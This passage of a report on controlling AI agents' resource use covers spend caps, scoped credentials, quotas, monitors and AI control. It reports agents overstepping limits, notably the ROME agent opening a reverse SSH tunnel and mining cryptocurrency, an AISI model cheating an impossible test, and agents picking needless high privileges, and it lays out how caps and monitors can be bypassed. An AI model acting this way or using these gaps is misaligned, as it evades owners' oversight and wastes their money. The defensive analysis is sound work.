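### Google Cloud spend caps

Google's caps cover less, since each one applies to a single service within a single project. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced them in July as a public preview. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services. The Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, provide AI models, while Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions run customers' programs on demand. Ordinary rented servers aren't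 on the list. An owner who caps each of the four services at $500 a month has allowed $2,000 in total.

Google shortens the delay by estimating costs. Actual charges usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, so for certain services Google multiplies usage by the list price and compares that estimate with the cap. The estimate leaves out discounts and credits, so if a customer pays 20% less than the list price, a $500 cap takes effect when the real bill is about $400. For services without a quick estimate, the usual reporting delay applies. Nambi says caps on AI services trigger within minutes, so a cap on Cloud Run may be slower.

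When the estimate passes the cap, Google Cloud blocks new use of the service. Requests already under way run to completion, and the customer pays for them. Their cost is W in the formula. Charges also continue for fixed commitments and for persistent resources, such as compute and storage that the customer keeps running. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, because they have to pay any overshoot. For an agent spending $50,000 an hour, even a five-minute delay would require a margin of more than $4,000.

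According to the current documentation, Google lifts a block automatically at the start of the next month and resets the total to zero, although Nambi wrote in July that a block stays in place until somebody lifts it. If an agent in a loop reaches a $500 cap on the evening of 31 May, it can start again on 1 June and reach the cap a second time. The owner could pay $1,000, plus two overshoots, within a few hours.

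A cap lifted by hand won't take effect again that month unless the owner raises its amount, so somebody who lifts it on the 10th to let an urgent job finish may leave the service without a cap for the next three weeks. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps and ends any block in force. The agent shouldn't have permission to lift caps or change a project's billing account.

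| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project | One service in one project |
| Warnings | 50%, 75%, 90%, and a ten-day forecast | 50%, 80%, 100% |
| Action at the cap | Stops the project's resources | Blocks new use of the service |
| Earlier action | Optional, about 7, 5 and 4 days ahead | None |
| How service resumes | The owner raises the limit | By hand, or automatically the next month |

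Google's cap is probably the better protection for an agent that mainly calls Gemini models, because it acts within minutes. If an agent rents servers, only the AWS limit would stop them.

### The DN42 bill

An agent that rented servers caused one of the best-known overspends of 2026. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of equipment that connects the internet. On 9 May, an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent wrote that it had a deadline, because the AWS key from its user would expire the following week.

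The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. InfoQ reports that the community estimated a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator stopped the agent after about a day and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

At list price, that server model costs a little over $2 an hour, so five of them cost about $260 a day, which is too little to account for that figure. If servers had made up the whole bill, the agent would have had to run about 125 of them for 24 hours.

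Kelly summarises the operator's later explanation that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, a file listing resources for AWS to create. The deployments duplicated the servers, the load balancers that spread traffic among them, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. Outgoing traffic may have added to the cost, since Lan Tian devotes part of the account to wasting it. Neither Kelly nor InfoQ breaks down the bill. The operator said AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894, but Kelly couldn't check the operator's statements against public records.

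If the explanation is right, the extra servers were an emergent acquisition. A reviewer who read the template would have seen five servers in it, and might well have rejected even those, but the template would not have shown how many times the agent would deploy it.

The average rate was $6,531 ÷ 24, or about $272 an hour. Suppose the operator had set a cap of $100, which the agent would have reached after about 22 minutes at that rate. Leaving aside requests under way, and assuming that the cap stopped the servers as well as new purchases, the formula gives:

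| Delay | Calculation | Estimated final bill |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $100 + $272 × 1 | $372 |
| 24 hours | $100 + $272 × 24 | $6,631 |

With the 24-hour delay, the cap would have taken effect after the operator had already stopped the agent. It would have saved nothing.

The spending rate probably wasn't constant, because each deployment added servers billed by the hour. If the number of copies grew steadily from zero, the rate would have reached about $544 an hour by the end of the day. The agent would have passed $100 after about three hours, and blocking it an hour later would have left a bill of roughly $180. So a cap works better against this kind of growth if it acts early, while the agent holds few servers, than if it acts at the end of the day, after the most expensive hours.

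A block on new purchases alone would have done less. At the four-hour mark the agent would have been renting servers costing about $90 an hour, and the charges would have continued until somebody shut the servers down. Likewise, the key's expiry would have prevented the agent from using it to rent more servers, but wouldn't have stopped the ones already running.

Kelly points out that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set any alerts. We therefore can't judge from this case how well AWS's budget tools would have worked. The operator found out from repeated charges to a credit card.

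### Checking the budget before each purchase

The overshoot would disappear if the cap could act before the agent used anything. In December, AWS announced a product of this kind, Bedrock Gateway, which sits between a company's applications and the AI models they call. Each user, group or application can have a dollar budget, which the gateway enforces before a request reaches the model, according to a speech by AWS chief executive Matt Garman reported in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*.

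Checking the budget before each request can still allow overspending if several requests arrive together. Suppose $10 of the budget remains, and the agent sends 100 calls at once that cost up to $2 each. If the gateway counts only completed spending, it may let all 100 through, for a total of up to $200. The same problem can occur when several agents share one budget.

The remedy is to reserve the money first. Write S for completed spending, R for the amount reserved for requests under way, and m for the most that the next request can cost. The gateway allows the request only if

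S + R + m ≤ C

It then adds m to R. When the request finishes, the gateway removes m from R and adds the actual cost to S. Since the actual cost is never more than m, S + R never exceeds C. In the example, the gateway would allow five calls and refuse the other 95 until some of the five had finished and cost less than $2.

Reserving money for a request requires a reliable maximum cost. For a call to a language model, the gateway can calculate this from the length of the input, a limit on the length of the answer, and the prices of input and output. A server has no maximum cost until somebody decides how long it may run. The gateway could reserve $60 for a month's rental, but then something has to shut the server down or renew the reservation when the month ends.

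The check also has to cover the right purchases. Kelly notes that many cost tools for AI meter only calls to language models. The DN42 agent ran up its bill by renting infrastructure, so even a perfect meter on its model calls would have missed the expense. An agent that holds its own cloud key can also bypass the gateway and buy directly from the provider.

### What a spending cap catches

A spending cap works on resource use that costs money, shows up quickly in the billing data, and happens inside the account the cap covers. The duplicated servers at DN42 cost money and were in one AWS account, but the operator learned of them too late. The accounting agent's calls also cost money, and only a cap with a very short delay would have limited the damage.

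Anything an agent gets for free doesn't count towards a spending cap. Help Net Security describes thieves who collected keys that programmers had left in public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A working key can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a thief, but confirming that it works costs almost nothing. The price-comparison agent's three hundred free shop accounts wouldn't trigger a spending cap either.

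A spending cap counts prepaid resources when the agent buys them but may not count their later use. If the cap covers only new payments, the price-comparison agent could add its $2,148 of saved server credit to a month's $500 budget and use $2,648 worth of services at once. To prevent this, the owner would need a separate limit on how many servers the agent may run.

A spending cap also doesn't cover purchases made outside the project it applies to. An agent that reaches its Gemini cap could call another company's model, if it has a key for one, or start a second project with no cap. Each provider would correctly measure its own sales, but not the agent's total spending, so the owner would have to add up the bills.

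## Scoped credentials and cloud quotas

Scoped credentials and quotas can block some actions that spending caps miss, because the service checks them when the agent makes a request, whether or not the request costs money. A scoped credential is a key or token that permits only named actions on named resources, often for a limited time. A quota limits how many units of a resource an account may hold or request.

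### How a service handles one request

Suppose the price-comparison agent tries to rent a third server. It sends the host a request with its token attached, and the host's software checks four things:

1. Does the token permit this action, starting a server?
2. Does it permit the action on this resource, the price-comparison project?
3. Is the token still valid, or has it expired?
4. Would the new server take the project over its quota?

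For the fourth check, let H be the number of servers the project holds, k the number requested and Q the quota. The host grants the request only if

H + k ≤ Q

With a quota of two servers and two already created, the host refuses to create a third, even though the agent still has $168 to spend. The host creates the servers itself, so it can count them without waiting for billing data. On AWS, a launch that would exceed the quota also fails, according to *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

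The agent might instead request a second project, which is free. Google Cloud applies most of its quotas to each project separately, so on a similar host, a second project would allow two more servers. If the token doesn't permit creating projects or accounts, the request fails at the first check.

### Least privilege

Scoped credentials apply the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted access to be denied by default, so that somebody has to grant each permission.

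Coding agents usually start with broad access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that an installed agent inherits access to its user's files, credentials and network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the agent's current task rather than to its identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond that task. The price-comparison agent could have a token that lets it start servers while it sets up the site, then one that only lets it restart them.

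### Expiry and permissions boundaries

GitHub, a code-hosting site, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named projects and permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites these tokens and proposes measuring "authority-time", which combines how much elevated access an agent has with how long it has it. If the price-comparison agent gets a new one-hour token for each of its four weekly data purchases, it can buy data during 4 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, whereas a permanent key would let it buy at any time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a new short-lived credential for every operation.

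As in the DN42 case, expiry wouldn't stop any servers that the agent had already rented.

A permissions boundary is a ceiling on what a user or program can ever do in an account. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that the boundary grants nothing by itself. If G is the set of permissions that an administrator grants, B the boundary, and S a further limit on one temporary session, the agent can normally use only the permissions in all three:

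effective permissions = G ∩ B ∩ S

Say G lets the agent start servers, stop servers and create keys. B covers starting servers, stopping servers and reading bills, and S covers only starting servers. The agent can then only start servers. If somebody later grants it full administrator rights by mistake, B and S still limit it to starting servers.

The formula has an exception on AWS, where a resource such as a storage folder can have its own list of who may use it. If that list names the agent's session directly, the agent gets access even if the boundary doesn't allow it. An explicit denial overrides any grant, so an owner who wants a firm limit should explicitly deny access instead of just leaving it out of the boundary.

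### What a quota counts

Google Cloud has allocation quotas, which limit how much of a resource a project can hold at once, and rate quotas, which limit how much it can use per minute or per day. Once an agent reaches an allocation quota, it has to delete something to make room, whereas it can get past a rate quota by waiting.

How much a quota limits an agent also depends on what the quota counts. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, EC2 server quotas count the virtual processors of running servers, separately in each region. An agent with room for two servers per region could run twenty across ten regions. Stopped servers don't count, so it could also keep a reserve of them and run two at a time in each region.

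Default quotas can be very strict. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default quota limits a customer's standard servers to five virtual processors in total per region. Each server the DN42 agent rented had 48, so this quota would have blocked the first one.

But AWS also raises these quotas automatically as a customer uses more, and Google Cloud has a tool that requests increases when a project gets close to its limit. Providers use quotas to allocate capacity, and they have no reason to keep an agent's resource use low when a customer is paying for it. An agent that uses its full quota every month may end up with a larger one, so an owner who relies on a quota should check periodically that it hasn't changed.

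### Gaps in the limits

A permission broad enough for a task may also let an agent gain more than the task needs. For example, permission to start a server often doesn't specify what the server itself may do. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is authorized to spend $20 on a server with read-only access, but the provider delivers one with an administrator's credential. The price, order and receipt are all correct, so the purchase passes a spending check. AWS partly guards against this by requiring separate permissions to launch a server and to give it a particular role.

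OAuth, the standard many websites use to give an app limited access to a user's account, has a similar weakness. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth scopes cover kinds of operation, such as making payments, when the task may require only one particular payment.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource until a program has looked up what the resource can actually do. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They defined the sequences in advance, so the tests don't measure how well the method handles a provider whose records are incomplete. They also note that a purchased credential may keep working after a refund.

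An agent that can grant permissions can get around its own limits. AWS gives the example of an administrator, María, who lets an employee, Zhang, create user accounts. Zhang's permissions boundary keeps him out of the company's file storage, but he can create a user who has access. AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting Zhang with the storage. She can limit the damage by requiring every new user to have a boundary that she wrote, and by preventing Zhang from editing or removing it. The same precaution makes sense for an agent that passes credentials to helpers.

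*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a less visible form of this problem, in which an agent can't access some data but can approve someone else's request for it. A reviewer who checks the agent's permissions one at a time could easily miss this. The owner also has to keep the agent from editing its own boundary, requesting a bigger quota, or lifting its spending cap.

A host's tokens and quotas cover only what the host controls. The price-comparison agent can still open its three hundred free shop accounts with just an email address, and each shop will see a single ordinary customer. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict which websites the agent can submit forms on, or not give it an email address for sign-ups.

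### How much unneeded access agents have

Much of the data on workplaces comes from companies that sell access controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% of whom said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* covers another survey, of 202 IT and security leaders. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% gave them least-privilege permissions, so at least some of that confidence must be misplaced.

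The security companies Cyera and Oso directly measured permission use by people, not agents. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions. They used 4% of these over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Some of the unused permissions are presumably for rare jobs, such as an annual audit, that a 90-day window would miss. The figure matters for agents because many of them run with a person's access. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% of organisations let agents work under human identities.

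In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users download to teach an agent a new job. They found that 6,590 of the skills (9.6%) did something sensitive that a user's task didn't call for. One was supposed to graph the user's recent work sessions, but it also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history for sending out.

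Agents also choose more access than they need without being pushed to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools. Any of the six tools could do the job. Six models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

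This got worse when the researchers added temporary faults, such as connection errors, to the low-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating phones also granted apps unneeded permissions in ordinary pop-ups, without any attacker involved. Newer models may show more restraint, but an owner is safer withholding the high-privilege tool than relying on the agent not to use it.

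### Working out permissions from the task

A person's job is too varied for an administrator to set new permissions for every task. But an agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and predict the permissions it needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100. The riskiest permissions counted for three points and the safest for one, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points.

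Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. The average task kept 4.85 points, of which only about 0.53 were excess. However, the 84.4% includes permissions that tasks needed, and 23% of tasks in that setup lost at least one needed permission. Noyan had set a target of below 10% for this share beforehand, and none of the versions met it. The model also depends on the task description, so an attacker who can alter the description can obtain more permissions.

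*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests five systems that decide whether an agent may take an action, using 97 everyday tasks from an existing security test. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and changes a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker might want the agent to use the same tool to redirect a different payment. A rule that only lists permitted tools must either allow both actions or block both.

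For each task, the researchers offered each system many actions that the task didn't need and recorded which it allowed, giving more weight to harmful ones. A simple list of the tools each task required let through 35.5% of the unneeded access. These are the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the systems' decisions:

| System | Unneeded access allowed | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
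| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | None |
| AC4A | 11.1% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | −3.4 points |

The auto mode figure comes from a smaller set of actions, because the agent didn't always attempt the ones the researchers asked for.

Progent lists the tools and inputs permitted for each task, then updates the list as results come in. After the agent reads the landlord's notice, for instance, Progent can narrow what the agent may do next. When Sharma and colleagues switched off the updates, unneeded access rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary actions that Progent allowed barely changed. So permissions fixed before a run can be looser than necessary, because nobody yet knows which file or payment the task will involve.

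### Failed tasks and approval requests

The table shows that task failure under narrow permissions depends heavily on how a system sets the limits, although the usual objection is that agents will keep failing or keep interrupting people to ask for more. Progent and AC4A allowed similar amounts of unneeded access, but Progent did not reduce the number of completed tasks, while AC4A reduced it by more than a third.

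Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they repaired skills that did too much. Deleting the excess actions left only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks working, because an action that one task doesn't need may be essential to another. When they instead made each action available only if the current task needed it, all 249 tasks worked, and the number of excess actions fell by 89%.

The worry about interruptions has more support. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If narrow permissions lead to many more requests, people will probably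 check each one less carefully. Many users also avoid requests by writing standing rules, some broad enough to permit almost any command.

Auto mode, which has a program check the agent's actions instead of a person, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the gap is large. The result is consistent with auto mode's poor score in the *Ajar* test, because the program mainly checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and an unneeded permission may be none of these. The program can still catch extreme cases. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full control of the account, and auto mode stopped it.

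Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. This supports putting permissions in the plan, where the owner can approve them together, and saving separate requests for exceptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging these systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

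Exceptions need an expiry date too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that individually reasonable additions can add up to excessive access.

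## Monitors that look for unexpected resource use

The price-comparison agent has permission to run programs on its two servers, including programs that have nothing to do with prices. If the agent ran one of these at night, when the site has few visitors, it wouldn't need a third server or more money, so neither its quota nor its spending cap would block the program.

A monitor might notice unexpected resource use. A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's actions, or the traces they leave, and can raise an alarm or block an action. A meter compares an amount with a limit, whereas a monitor checks whether a use of resources belongs to the task. It should let the agent pay $50 for a weekly batch of price data, but flag the purchase of a $3 gift card.

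To judge whether an action is unexpected, the monitor needs something to compare it with, such as a description of the task, the approved plan, or a record of how the agent normally behaves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. It can then trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

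### What a monitor reads

| Evidence | What it might show about the price-comparison agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A server contacts an address unrelated to any shop or supplier | Why the agent made the connection |
| Cost estimates | Model calls cost three times as much as on a normal Sunday | Anything free or already paid for |
| Action log | The agent creates a second key just after renting a server | What a program does after the agent starts it |
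| Visible reasoning | The agent writes that a spare server might be useful later | Purposes that the model doesn't write down |

Visible reasoning is the text that many models write before they act, often called a chain of thought. It can help where the other records are ambiguous. An agent may rent a third server to handle doubled traffic or to keep in reserve, and the action log will look the same either way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could make the text less useful.

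The monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring. The model may review the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical, and that the records are spread among companies that don't share them. In their example, a bank uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. The bank's monitor would probably cover only part of what those agents do.

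### Unusual costs on Google Cloud

When Google introduced its spend caps in July, it also announced alerts for unusual spending on AI services. Nambi explains that the tool learns from a project's history how much each service normally costs per day, allowing for seasonal patterns, so the owner doesn't have to choose a threshold. It uses early signs of cost to send its alert before Google reports the actual charges. The alert lists the three billing items that contributed most to the rise. At launch, the tool covered the same four services as the caps.

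Suppose the price-comparison agent usually spends $6 on Gemini calls on a weekday and $2 on a Sunday. If it spends $6 one Sunday, the tool may flag it because that is three times the normal amount. Even $6 every day comes to only $180 a month, so this spending wouldn't reach a $500 monthly cap. But a big shopping weekend could triple the agent's spending for a good reason, and the owner would still get an alert.

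The tool is partly a meter, since it measures only amounts and has no information about what the task requires. If the agent has made needless Gemini calls since its first day, the tool treats their cost as normal. It also can't detect when an agent finds a new use for a machine that costs the same however it is used.

### The ROME incident

A team used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. The agent could call tools and run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

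*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, reports that the first alarm came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform repetitive calculations to earn digital money. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

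The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. SSH is a standard way to control a machine remotely. Firewalls often block connections from outside but allow a machine inside to connect out, and a reverse tunnel uses that outgoing connection to let the outside computer in. The agent had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs, the processors the team was renting for training. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

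The timestamps and the logs together are good evidence that the agent did these things, but there is much less evidence about why. The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools, which might suggest that they helped it towards some goal. But its account of the incident doesn't mention the agent spending the money on anything or scoring better because of it. The team had drawn training data from about a million public code repositories, so the agent may simply have reproduced commands like those it had seen there. The account also leaves out how many GPUs the agent used for mining and for how long, so it is hard to judge the size of the loss.

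Reviewing a plan could not have revealed the mining. A plan for the training run would list the tasks, the GPUs and the expected hours, but the agent chose its commands later, while working on each task.

A limit on the number of GPUs wouldn't have noticed either. Suppose a team has a quota of 64 GPUs and is using all of them, and the agent turns four to mining. The number in use is still 64, so the agent hasn't exceeded the quota. The only effect on the bill comes from the delay. If the speed of training is proportional to the number of GPUs doing it, a 30-day run will take

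30 × 64 / 60 = 32 days

and cost 6.7% more. A team could easily put that down to an ordinary hold-up. The firewall noticed because it was checking where the traffic went and what it looked like, rather than how many processors were in use.

After the incident, the team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar behaviour. It then built training tasks that included a temptation to act unsafely, such as changing protected system files as a shortcut while editing code. It paired these tasks with examples of an agent completing them safely, and used the examples in later training.

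AISI had a smaller incident during a test of a model's hacking skills. Its staff had accidentally made the test impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information. A meter on AISI's own computers wouldn't have counted the computing that the model used on the outside service.

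### Whether agents seek resources by default

Omohundro argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, which would make incidents like these unsurprising. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) puts a version of this argument into mathematics. It describes an agent's situation as a set of states connected by actions, with a reward function that gives each state a value. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more of it. Agents "tend to" take an action if it is the best one for most reward functions.

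A simple example shows the reasoning. An agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome a, and the second lets the agent choose between b and c. Take any reward function that makes a the best outcome. Swapping the values of a and b gives a reward function that makes b the best, and swapping a and c gives one that makes c the best. So for every reward function that favours the first door there are two that favour the second, and the second is the better choice for two-thirds of them. With n outcomes behind the second door, the share is

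n / (n + 1)

or 90% when n is nine. Turner and colleagues prove that many decision problems have symmetries of this kind. Their result is about agents that always choose the best action for their reward function, and they left its extension to real trained systems for later work.

Gallow (2024) objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

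Gallow then asks how an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave more choices for later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping the agent's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources as such.

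The option that gives an agent more choices later can also be the one more likely to kill it. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of the possible plans start with playing.

Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues about the two doors, but disagrees about how much acquiring resources is like choosing the second door. Turner and colleagues treat money as a clear example of power because it is useful for so many goals. But an agent has to give up something to get money, if only time, and for some goals that is a bad exchange.

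Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the option also improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to being such an option.

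Most real choices gain the agent some possibilities and cost it others, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can then predict every choice. In a version of the proof's example with four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Its chance of getting an outcome it likes is:

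| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| It likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| It likes only one | 33% | 50% |

The first agent seeks power that protects it from the one bad result, while the second seeks power that helps it reach the one good result. Predicting which kind an agent will seek requires some knowledge of its goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal, but that exception doesn't cover a price-comparison agent with $500 a month.

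More recent papers have mostly narrowed the claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) builds on Gallow's work and concludes that arguments for power-seeking need more specific assumptions about how AI systems are built and what motivates them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the view that an agent has a reason to avoid human override whatever its goal, but concedes that this only establishes an incentive. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing how strong that incentive is. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the critics have changed what evidence the safety concern requires but haven't removed the concern.

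ROME is evidence that an agent can take resources its task doesn't need, but a single case can't show how common this is. An owner setting up a monitor needs some idea of the frequency, because it largely determines how many of the alarms will be genuine.

### False alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

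1 × 0.90 = 0.9 genuine alarms

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 112 is genuine, even though the monitor is right about 99% of actions. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, one person will spend more than eight hours a day on them and find a real problem slightly less than once a day.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

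genuine share of alarms = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same monitor looks much better when harmful actions are more common:

| Harmful actions per day | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

A test with many harmful actions can lead an owner to overestimate how well the monitor will perform in ordinary use.

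Companies already have trouble with volumes like these. Srikumar and Nguyen write that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), a report on research from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, says that people at Anthropic read a total of roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week. The imagined monitor would produce about 700 false alarms a week.

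Letting the monitor block actions by itself saves the reviewer's time but disrupts the work. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, a task with 50 such actions has a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The owner could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but any fallible monitor would then miss more harmful actions. AISI revised one of its monitors, which looks for models that cheat in tests, several times to reduce false alarms. It treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a minimum because the monitor may have missed some.

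A better way to reduce false alarms is to check two kinds of evidence against each other, as the ROME team did with its firewall alerts and tool logs. Suppose one monitor checks network traffic and another checks the action log, each with the error rates above, and the owner reviews only the actions that both flag. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 100 a day to one, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be genuine. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because some legitimate actions, such as the first purchase from a new data seller, would look unusual in both records.

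### Monitors in AI control

AI control is the branch of AI safety that tries to prevent harm even if a model is working against its owner. In a typical arrangement, one model does the work and a monitor rates how suspicious each action looks. The system lets ordinary actions through and blocks the most suspicious ones or sends them to a person. People can check only a few actions, so a large part of the monitor's job is to select which ones they should check.

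OpenAI monitors in layers, according to NDTV Profit's October article *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For much of its traffic, a lightweight first screen catches as much as possible, even if that produces some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines what the screen flagged, along with a random 5% of what it passed. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

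With the numbers above, the random sample would add about 495 actions a day to the AI reviewer's work. It would catch a harmful action only once every 200 days, because the first screen misses one every ten days and the sample would include one in twenty of those. The sample is more useful for finding out whether the first screen is missing more harmful actions than its designers expected.

Thorough checking also costs money and takes time. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time check on a model's output can add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Checking afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but by then the action has already happened. Help Net Security reported in June that OpenAI's reviews of its internal coding agents came about 30 minutes afterwards. Half an hour of mining on a few GPUs would cost little, but a tunnel could let an outsider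 copy a lot of data in that time.

The evidence may also get worse. Taylor and colleagues found in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

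## What plan checks and runtime checks can guarantee in principle

A better monitor would miss fewer harmful actions, but no monitor can enforce every rule, however good it is. Computer scientists have worked out where the limits lie, mostly by studying security software that controls untrusted programs. Suppose the owner of the price-comparison agent wants it to follow four rules:

- Never spend over $500.
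- Release every server eventually.
- Release every server within 24 hours.
- Acquire no more than the task needs.

These sound similar, but they need very different controls.

### Safety and liveness

In the theory, a run is a list of actions in the order they happen, such as "rent server A, buy data, release server A". The list may be endless, because a service like a website has no planned end.

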